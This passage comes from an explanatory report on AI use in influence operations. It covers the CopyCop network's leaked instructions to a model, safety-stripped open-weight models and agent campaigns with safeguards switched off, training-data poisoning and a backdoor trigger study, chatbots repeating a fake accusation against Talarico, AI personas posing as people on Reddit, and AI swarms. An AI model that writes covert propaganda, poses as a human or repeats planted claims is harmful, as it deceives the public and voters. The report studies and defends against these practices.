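| Dark Clark | Mainly reports to superiors | 5 |

The operators of the campaign against OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found that the claim did not spread beyond X and that most posts drew little or no response. The Burke Institute's posts also got few views, although the Telegram channels linked to the operation typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the institute listed at least three current or former Council experts as affiliates, none of whom had heard of the institute.

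Across its 30 cases, OpenAI found that operations tended to reach further when they got their material into real media outlets than when they relied on fake social media accounts. The table shows no obvious connection between how much text ChatGPT wrote for an operation and the operation's grade. This supports the skeptics' argument that attention is scarcer than content.

Some operators now ask models to help manage or plan campaigns as well as write text. In spring 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its model Claude to manage more than 100 AI personas on X and Facebook. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each post, which made the operation something like a small AI swarm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert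 campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the model refused.

The OpenAI *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who asked ChatGPT to help automate and expand their work. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, and used ChatGPT to write messages urging a former Chinese police officer living there to speak about the failures of American policy. If the officer had agreed, a real person would have delivered their message to a real audience. This campaign didn't spread far either. Operators now ask for help with planning and automation more often, but people still ran the two operations with the highest grades, both from October 2026, and used ChatGPT as an assistant.

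### CopyCop's leaked instructions

The most detailed evidence of how propagandists instruct a model comes from academic researchers without access to any company's records. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied CopyCop, a network of pro-Russian websites that pose as news outlets. They collected 2,646 French articles that 84 of these sites published between December 2024 and December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 articles by human journalists from the publisher of Ouest-France, a newspaper the network has impersonated.

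The researchers used a language model to search the CopyCop articles for traces of the instructions behind them. They found traces in 238 articles, about 9% of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites. In 81 of these, the model that wrote the article had adopted a persona, usually an expert with more than 30 years of experience. Another 42 contained stray English, including hybrids such as "But may be que". The remaining 115 contained the model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Emmanuel Macron.

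One article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein included the full list of ten instructions given to the model, along with its report on how it had followed each one. The operators had told the model to rewrite an existing article in French, change the wording and remove any reference to other media. They wanted it to condemn Macron, Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leaders, dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them, and speak well of Vladimir Putin. They also told it not to mention anyone who wasn't in the original, which is hard to reconcile with the orders to condemn Macron and Zelenskyy. Similar instructions would explain a claim in another article that Macron's government was ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening "an already critical economic situation".

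The checklist comes from a single article, but the operators seem to have used similar instructions for the rest of the collection. About 11% of the sentences in a typical CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, which would fit an instruction to remove references to other media. CopyCop's articles were also more negative, increasingly so towards the end. Nearly 10% of them shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. Some of these differences might appear between any propaganda site and any newspaper, whether or not a language model was involved. The leaked instructions are therefore stronger evidence than these statistics that CopyCop used a language model.

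Musser's estimate of what propaganda costs assumed that most propagandists would pay someone to check a model's drafts. CopyCop's operators often seem to have avoided this expense and published articles that nobody had read. As a result, articles on a French news site contained English notes to the editor.

Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model. Recorded Future had attributed the articles to versions of Llama 3, an open-weight family from Meta, including two that other people had modified so that they no longer refuse requests. The researchers tested this with a method based on rewriting. A language model asked to rewrite a text tends to change less if a model wrote the original than if a person did. They measured the similarity between the original and the rewritten text as

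similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text)

If rewriting a 1,000-character passage takes 400 edits and leaves the length unchanged, the similarity is 0.6. All three suspected Llama models changed CopyCop's articles less than the newspaper's, as the researchers had predicted. But so did two models that nobody had suspected, Mistral and the related model Zephyr, and the difference was largest for Mistral. A Google model changed CopyCop's articles more than the newspaper's, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba showed no clear difference.

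Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators probably used Llama 3 and may also have used Mistral models. Their test gives stronger evidence that a language model wrote the articles than it does about which model. If a model that nobody suspects can get the highest score, Llama's passing the test is only weak evidence that the operators used Llama. Either way, the likely candidates are open-weight models.

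### Which operations get caught

A company can investigate only what people do with its own models. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI's models had not produced the articles on the website, and the company found the site only because the operators had used ChatGPT to promote it. If they had written the promotional posts with an open-weight model, OpenAI would not have found the site. The 30 operations it has exposed are therefore not a representative sample, and they can't be used to estimate how many others exist.

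The operations that have been discovered may be the careless ones. Dark Clark's operators typed accounts of a secret operation into an American company's chatbot, and Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught. Sneer Review's operators gave the same company a description of their methods, and CopyCop's operators published their instructions to the language model. More careful propagandists would leave fewer traces, and some of them might be more successful.

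But an operation can hardly become very successful without attracting attention. A false story that reaches millions also reaches journalists and fact-checkers, who can expose it without access to anyone's ChatGPT account. French officials and Recorded Future, for example, documented CopyCop by studying its websites. Operations are most likely to escape notice if they reach few people, or if they persuade through private conversations or selected true facts, which leave no false story to trace. The known cases are therefore better evidence against huge undetected successes than against many small ones.

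Operators' exaggerations have the opposite effect, making influence operations look more successful than they are. In 2024 OpenAI placed Stop News, a Russian operation, in Category 3, partly because it appeared to have partnerships with real organizations. A year later, OpenAI (2025) found that these partnerships were probably fictional. People who run influence operations have superiors or clients to satisfy, so they have reason to exaggerate in their internal reports. Outside evidence supports Dark Clark's grade, but a claim that appears only in an operator's own report deserves little weight.

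### What account bans achieve

A ban from ChatGPT takes away a tool but leaves an operation's websites, money and staff in place. The Social Research Center's employees could go on writing without it. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but both Dark Clark and the Burke Institute's promoters got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

Banned operators also come back or switch to a competitor's model. Stop News was active again a year after OpenAI first reported on it. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivist" activity by Storm-2035, an Iranian network that Microsoft had exposed and OpenAI had banned in August 2024. The October edition links an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025 to the people behind A2Z, which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Refusals don't always stop a campaign either. The user who wanted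 to discredit Takaichi later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The publicity around a ban probably does more good than the ban itself. After OpenAI's October report, Middle East Monitor took down the invented journalists' author pages, although the posts on Daily Kos stayed up. Companies can also share what they know. Anthropic's published account allowed OpenAI to recognize the people behind A2Z, and OpenAI gave the authorities its information on both October cases.

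Stricter enforcement, however, gives operators a reason to move to models that no company can monitor. DC Weekly, which researchers connect with the same Russian campaign as CopyCop, used OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023, and by 2025 CopyCop was apparently running its own modified open-weight models. Nobody has shown that bans or refusals caused the change, and the operators may have wanted a cheaper model that would follow any instruction. But OpenAI learned about the Peruvian hoax from reports that its operators had written with ChatGPT. If they had used a model on their own computers, the story of the school in Lima might still look like an ordinary local controversy.

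## How planted falsehoods reach people through chatbots

A propagandist can benefit from a language model without using one, because a chatbot may repeat a false story from the web to someone who asked an honest question. Here the model's unreliability is directly harmful, since the user wants the truth and nobody has told the model to lie.

### Two routes into an answer

A planted story can enter a chatbot's answers through its training data or through live web search. The training route is slow. A propagandist publishes pages, and a program called a crawler, which copies websites automatically, adds some of them to a large archive. Developers take text from the archive, remove duplicates and pages they consider poor, and train a model on the rest. Training on a planted page makes the model slightly more likely to produce its sentences, so months later the model may repeat the claim without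 consulting any page.

A planted falsehood can reach chatbot users within hours through live search. Once a search engine lists the page containing it, a chatbot can find that page and base an answer on it, without any change to the model itself. If the search engine drops the page, the next user may get a better answer.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks for evidence of the training route in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda, had 37 English articles in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

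The presence of propaganda pages in Common Crawl, a web archive, doesn't show that any model learned from them. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, the first sentence of a known article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had copied that article at least 17 times. In the same test, the model didn't reproduce text from a site run by another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The researchers couldn't test the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared.

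A model that can complete an article from its first sentence also won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when someone asks about them. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but those documents trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing its answers about Ukraine.

Governments that control the media may have more success influencing chatbots through training data. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in Nature in which models answered questions about China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A propaganda network publishes a much smaller share of the text in English than these governments control in their own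 languages.

The evidence for live search is stronger. Chatbots often list the pages they used, and they sometimes repeat claims that are only hours old, too recent to have come from their training data. This happened during the 2026 Senate race in Texas.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that appeared to show a man accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, of sexually assaulting him at school in 2012. The accusation was false. The account used the name of a real former pupil, who denied the next day that he was the man in the video. He called the video "very bad AI" and Talarico a great teacher, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Talarico had taught English at the school named in the post, so anyone who checked that detail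 would have found it correct.

The video was probably AI-generated. A detection tool rated the two clips in the post 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-made, and the lip movements didn't fully match the sound. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, reached the same conclusion in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. Darren Linvill found that accounts sharing the new material had previously shared the group's work. In 2024, Storm-1516 had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

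The video spread first on social media. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, reports that 15 automated accounts shared it at once and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

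The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim when asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, also repeated it, citing pages that didn't mention the matter. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

A chatbot's answer to that question could be literally true and still mislead. Someone had accused Talarico, but only in a fake video, and an answer that leaves this out makes the accusation sound real.

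The Council's article argues that chatbots made the story seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible, but the article gives no figures for how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico. Many of those who did had probably seen or heard about the video already, so the chatbot would have confirmed a rumor they were trying to check.

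### Data voids

The chatbots had little reliable material to draw on. When Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October for reports about a video of Talarico's former student, it found none from an established outlet. Researchers call this kind of gap in reliable information a data void, a term they first used for search engines, which can only rank pages that exist. Data voids can also follow an attack or a disaster.

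An invented event always begins in a data void, because journalists can't refute a story before someone tells it. The void around the Talarico story began to close within about a day, as fact-checkers published their findings. Other voids can last for years because the claim, such as a detailed one about a laboratory in Armenia, is too obscure for reporters to cover.

If a Senate candidate faced a credible accusation of this kind, newspapers would probably report it, so a careful reader might take the lack of coverage as a clue that the accusation is false. A chatbot that summarizes the pages it finds may miss that clue, since none of those pages mentions the lack of coverage.

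Chatbots can also make mistakes in a data void without a propagandist's help. Fact-checkers at Full Fact found that Grok had mistaken footage of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT linked the same footage to an Israeli news report from 2024. Asking a chatbot whether a video is real may not help. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) describes a NewsGuard test in which leading chatbots failed to recognize 78 to 95% of unwatermarked AI-made videos.

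People sometimes then cite the error as a source. According to the AI Incident Database, this happened after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025. A Google summary falsely stated that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian blacklist, and people spreading that claim cited the summary as evidence.

### The dispute over LLM grooming

It's unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to influence chatbots or merely benefited when they repeated its story. The Pravda network is the main suspect in LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that chatbots absorb or retrieve it.

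The network had about 150 sites in early 2025, and Decode39 reports nearly 300 in 2026. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, or about 10,000 a day, copied from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models rather than human readers, as Meduza (2025) reports. That would explain the large output and small audience, but so would a cheap, automated operation whose managers judge it by the number of articles rather than readers.

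In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers supported disinformation (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They argued that data voids explained the failures better than grooming did.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website, reports that NewsGuard asked chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots confirmed the false claim. Alyukov's team asked instead whether Zelenskyy had banned it. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that this neutral version produced no links to Pravda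 sites.

NewsGuard's 2025 audit may also have included requests for propaganda. In a 2024 audit of the same ten products, NewsGuard presented each false story as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who openly wanted disinformation. A chatbot that never misled an honest user but obeyed every request for propaganda would have failed a third of that test. If the 2025 audit used the same mixture, its 33% figure doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user.

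Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three covered well-known claims that news organizations had already debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. They entered each prompt four times into each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 4 × 4 × 2 × 13 = 416 answers. Of these, 34 cited a Pravda site:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
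|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Well-known, debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The overall rate of 8% therefore depends on the mix of well-known and obscure claims. It would have been zero with only well-known claims and 12.5% with only obscure ones. Neither audit used a random sample of the questions people ask, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary users encounter planted claims.

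The audits also differed in what they counted. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their study, only 4 of the 34 answers citing Pravda used it to support a false claim. Timing could also have affected the results, since NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to some of the claims and may have helped fill the voids that the second study tested.

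The results support data voids as an explanation of when Pravda's articles surface, but they don't rule out grooming. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day is likely to have something on subjects that nobody else covers. If its operators wanted to influence chatbots, one would expect them to succeed on obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately.

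Pravda also can't account for most of the errors in the study, since 17 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation did so without a Pravda link. Gemini had the highest error rate, 13.5%, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have drawn on other sites or its training data, or accepted what the question implied.

### NewsGuard's 2026 audit

NewsGuard's more recent test, run with NPR in July 2026, is a better guide to what honest users see because none of its prompts asked for propaganda. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

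The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR marked them strictly, also counting muddled answers as failures. For example, Meta AI treated a fake video as a genuine report by the French magazine Le Point, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

NPR then compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, counting only complete failures to challenge a story. A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the links, but the search engines' AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

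This weakens the case that chatbots make planted falsehoods more dangerous, since people who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine instead. But the stories had been circulating for days to months and fact-checkers had already examined them, whereas the Talarico claim was less than a day old when the chatbots repeated it.

### How many people are exposed

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to follow elections in mid-October 2026, according to a Pew survey of 5,273 people. Most of these users wanted information about candidates or issues. But about half of adults use chatbots for some purpose, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

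Bode and Groome describe research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on queries to Grok and on donated ChatGPT conversations. Between 5 and 18% of the queries were political, and far more of them asked for facts, such as the election date, than for advice on how to vote. Nagler counted queries about politics in general, while Pew counted people seeking information about one election, so this range doesn't contradict Pew's 8%. People who donate their conversations may also differ from other users.

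A rough calculation gives a sense of scale:

share of adults misled = share asking chatbots about the election × share of those asking about the planted claim × share of answers that mislead

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the people in Pew's 8% asked a chatbot about a particular planted story, and that a quarter of them got a bad answer. That would be 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0002 of adults, or 1 in 5,000. The 1 in 100 is an assumption, and a scandal in a close race could attract much more interest. But even if ten times as many people asked, chatbots would mislead only 1 adult in 500.

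Search summaries have a much larger potential audience. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in August 2026. Google doesn't let people turn the feature off, and it displayed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions in the NPR test.

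Many people may not check a summary's claims. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people opened fewer websites when a summary appeared. Readers of the summary about Talarico would have had to open its citations to discover that none of them contained the accusation.

More than half of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). But people can report only the errors they notice, and a planted claim in a data void is especially hard to check.

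### Warnings, better sources and refusals

In the first hours of the Talarico case, the chatbot could have helped by starting with a warning that the only source was an anonymous social media post and that no news organization had confirmed it. It could have said this without knowing whether the accusation was true. ChatGPT gave a similar warning in NPR's test, noting that figures for a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media. The warning needs to come first. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, told NPR that a caveat after several paragraphs of disinformation might not do much good.

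Companies can also rank reliable sites higher or block known propaganda sites. This should help when good sources exist but the chatbot relies on bad ones. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Blocking is less effective against new websites or a story that starts on X. Ranking can't solve a data void, where there is no reliable page on the topic to move to the top.

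Someone has to publish the accurate information that chatbots are missing. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks could greatly improve models' answers once they entered the training data, so corrections can spread through training data too. For false claims about voting, local election officials are often the best source. Bode and Groome describe work on "algorithmic poisoning", the manipulation of what AI systems tell people, by Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology and the political scientist Lia Merivaki. They call for more resources for election officials and closer coordination with AI companies. Linzer found a sizable communication gap between the two groups, which could delay corrections while a false claim spreads.

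Developers can filter planted material out of their data before training a model. DFRLab considers this especially important for open-weight models and smaller companies, which rely more on public archives and may filter them less carefully. Removing a falsehood after training is harder, although a chatbot with web search may still find a correction.

A chatbot that refuses to answer doesn't repeat a planted claim, and refusing can also make it look better in an audit. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* reports that NewsGuard's 2024 test put refusals in the same category as successful debunkings. The error rates NewsGuard measured later rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025. Part of that rise may therefore have come from chatbots that had gained web search and started answering questions they used to decline.

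But a chatbot that declines every question about elections can't correct false rumors or tell people where to vote, and some users will turn to ordinary search results, which did worse than chatbots in NPR's test. A narrower refusal has fewer drawbacks. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That leaves users with the links and keeps a false answer off the top of the page, but in this case it happened only after someone had found the mistakes.

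## False agreement and general distrust

Even if disinformation doesn't change anyone's position on an issue, it could damage democracy by misleading people about what their fellow citizens think, or by making them unwilling to believe anything, including accurate news. Persuasion experiments don't measure either of these harms, so the small effects researchers have found outside the laboratory don't rule them out.

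### How an AI swarm would work

The Science paper that Marcus co-wrote in January 2026 is mainly about false agreement. In it, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

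Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) mostly repeated one message on a schedule. A swarm of AI agents could instead join a community under different personas. Suppose an operator wants a town to distrust its election office. One persona joins a parents' group as a nurse, and another joins a fishing forum as a retired bus driver. For weeks they chat about school lunches and fishing. Then each says in its own words that it has a bad feeling about how the office counts votes. Other personas like the posts, and the agents reuse whichever wording drew the most sympathy. A resident who belongs to both groups gets the impression that very different people share this worry, though nobody has made a claim that a fact-checker could test.

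The researchers call this synthetic consensus. The Max Planck Society, which employs one of them, describes it as the main danger in its summary, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*. The same technology could fake public outrage at one person. Thousands of personas could each abuse a journalist or an election official in a different way, and the target might leave public life before anyone worked out that the critics weren't real.

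False agreement can also reach people who never see the posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in Africa, where about 36% of people used the internet in 2025. Those who are online include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders, and what they read there spreads through radio talk shows and word of mouth. A reporter who treats social media as a measure of public feeling could pass on an invented consensus, and listeners couldn't inspect the accounts behind it. But an operator can't reach most of these listeners directly, and a skeptical radio host can stop the story.

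### Why independence matters

Agreement is evidence only to the extent that people reach their views separately. Suppose a resident reads ten comments by people who all say that the election office is careless with ballots. Suppose also that each independent comment makes the claim 1.5 times as likely, in the sense that it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten of them multiply the odds by

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

A resident who started out thinking the claim had a 1% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 99) should put it at about 37% after reading ten independent comments. But if one person wrote all ten, the other nine add no evidence, so the odds rise only by a factor of 1.5 and the probability to 1.5%. If that person is a propagandist who would have posted the same comments whether or not the claim was true, the probability should stay at 1%.

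Few people do this calculation, but many treat agreement among strangers as a sign that a story is at least partly true. Real people read the same news and copy one another, so their agreement is often weaker evidence than others assume, and a swarm would exploit that mistake.

The existence of swarms also causes a problem for residents who know about them. Suppose that a genuine commenter would call the office careless with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, which gives the same ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that there is a small probability q that a single operator controls the whole thread and would make all ten comments hostile in either case. The odds should then rise by a factor of

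(q + (1 − q) × 0.6¹⁰) / (q + (1 − q) × 0.4¹⁰)

| What the resident assumes about the ten comments | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability of the claim, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent people wrote them | 58 | 37% |
| One honest person wrote them all | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| One propagandist wrote them all | 1 | 1% |
| Probably independent, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a propagandist | 6.4 | 6% |
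| Probably independent, with a 1 in 100 chance of a propagandist | 1.6 | 1.6% |

A 1% suspicion that one operator wrote all ten comments removes nearly all their value as evidence, even though they are probably genuine. This is because ten independent people would rarely all agree, even about a true claim, whereas an operator could make ten accounts agree every time. Some disagreement would make a thread look less suspicious, but a careful operator could fake that too. The two harms are therefore connected, since a swarm may convince unsuspecting readers of a false consensus and also give suspicious readers reason to discount a real one.

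### The Reddit experiment

The best-known field test of AI personas ran from November 2024 to March 2025, when University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts and that a human reviewed the comments before posting. According to BGR, some of the personas claimed to be trauma counselors or political activists and tailored their arguments to users' Reddit histories.

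On this forum, the person who started a discussion can award a "delta" to a commenter who changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. Nobody in the community flagged the accounts as suspicious during the experiment, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025). The moderators found out when the researchers contacted them afterwards.

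The experiment is good evidence that AI personas can pass as people for months, even on a carefully moderated forum. It is weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because users went there to hear opposing arguments. It also didn't test false agreement, since the accounts argued with individual users and didn't try to make an opinion look popular. An invented trauma counselor does still mislead readers about who holds a view. The accounts were not an autonomous swarm, because people checked every comment.

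Similar experiments may be rare from now on. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the users had not consented, and that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Propagandists don't need ethics approval, so researchers may learn about the most effective swarms only after someone has used them.

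### The first agent campaigns

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) describes hundreds of agents, built on Chinese open-weight models, that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The campaigns were crude, but US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, and that in most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards.

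The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes one of the groups, the Israeli company IntelEye, in more detail. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said it had bought 10,000 social media accounts and given them to agents running on DeepSeek, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections, and commented on other posts to boost engagement. Sellek said the comments had not been very successful. He also said the company runs no influence campaigns and was testing how people could misuse AI models, which gives him a reason to play down the results.

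These campaigns had many agents, a common purpose and little supervision. It is less clear whether the agents kept up convincing identities or learned from people's reactions, which would distinguish a swarm from a more automated botnet. In October 2026, a month after the Times report, Schroeder and colleagues' paper on Africa still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. The paper sorts AI-enabled campaigns into four levels, and the known cases fit them roughly as follows.

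| Level | Division of labor | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People run the campaign and use a model to write or translate | DC Weekly, 2023 |
| Coordinated personas | Accounts have distinct identities, but people largely direct them | The commercial operation that ran over 100 personas with Claude, 2025 |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents respond to feedback and coordinate with less supervision | Possibly the agent campaigns of 2026 |
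| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims | None |

The researchers expect operations that combine people and models to come before fully autonomous ones. People would supply local knowledge, judgment and accounts that others already trust, and models would produce many varied messages. Ethiopia's government already has a "media army" of officials, paid activists and influencers who push the same messages, and AI could make such a network cheaper to run.

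An operator can fake support without a true swarm. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, from November 2026, describes a foreign network that published thousands of posts praising the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive and attacking controls on chip exports. Nobody has measured how many readers such campaigns mislead about public opinion, or whether those readers then change their own views. DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether they influence the public.

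### What simulations can add

Some researchers study swarms in simulated societies, where the swarms can do no harm. For *IO Factory* (2026), Olejnik, Dong and colleagues built an artificial social network with 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 propagandists, all played by a language model. They ran the simulation 13 times with the propagandists and 13 times without, and compared the civilians' opinions on a scale from 0 to 10.

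Campaigns to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects each moved average opinion by about 0.13 points. A separate campaign to reduce trust in public institutions moved it by 0.34. The first two campaigns ran together in one simulation and the third ran alone, so the larger shift isn't good evidence that spreading distrust is easier than promoting a cause.

The more serious limitation is that the researchers had to decide in advance how opinions change. When a civilian sees a relevant post, the program calculates

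change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust in the source × individual weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

A language model rates how persuasive the post is, which side it supports and how confident the model is in that reading. The researchers set the rules for the rest. If a civilian sees the same post again, the repetition weight falls, but ten differently worded posts count as ten new posts, even if they come from coordinated accounts. These rules cause the simulated civilians to make the mistake in the independence example, so the result can't show whether real people would make it.

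The simulation also gave the propagandists a large advantage. There was one for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians had some contact with them. Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is more useful for testing detection, because its designers know which accounts belong to the campaign.

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which people set up and which then post and comment by themselves. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) classified 673,127 posts and found that 1% were political propaganda. Fifty of the 93,714 agents wrote about half of it, and 69% of the comments under the propaganda posts were neither political nor propaganda. Sharing a website apparently isn't enough to make large numbers of agents spread one another's propaganda. But nobody had organized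 these agents into a campaign, and some accounts may have been humans pretending to be agents.

### Detecting coordination

Platforms usually find fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as accounts that post the same text, are active at the same hours or share technical traces. Platforms can do this without deciding which opinions are true. This method still works against some large networks. In August 2026, X announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted content against AI data centers, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

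Language models make two of these clues less useful because they can give each persona its own writing style and posting schedule. Investigators then have to look for subtler patterns, such as accounts that always take up a new theme within the same few days. Real political movements also show this pattern. For example, a campaign group might ask its members to write about a hospital closure on Monday evening. Their posts would be coordinated, but the members would be real people expressing their own opinions.

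Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent people if few accounts belonged to swarms. Suppose 100 of a platform's 100,000 accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine accounts. It would flag 90 fake accounts and 999 real ones, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to real people. A platform could use such a tool to choose accounts for closer investigation, but if it banned them automatically, it would mostly ban real people.

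In the Science paper, Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. The labels would have the same problem with false alarms, and they acknowledge that a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labeled. They see detection as a way to make attacks harder, not as a complete defense. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

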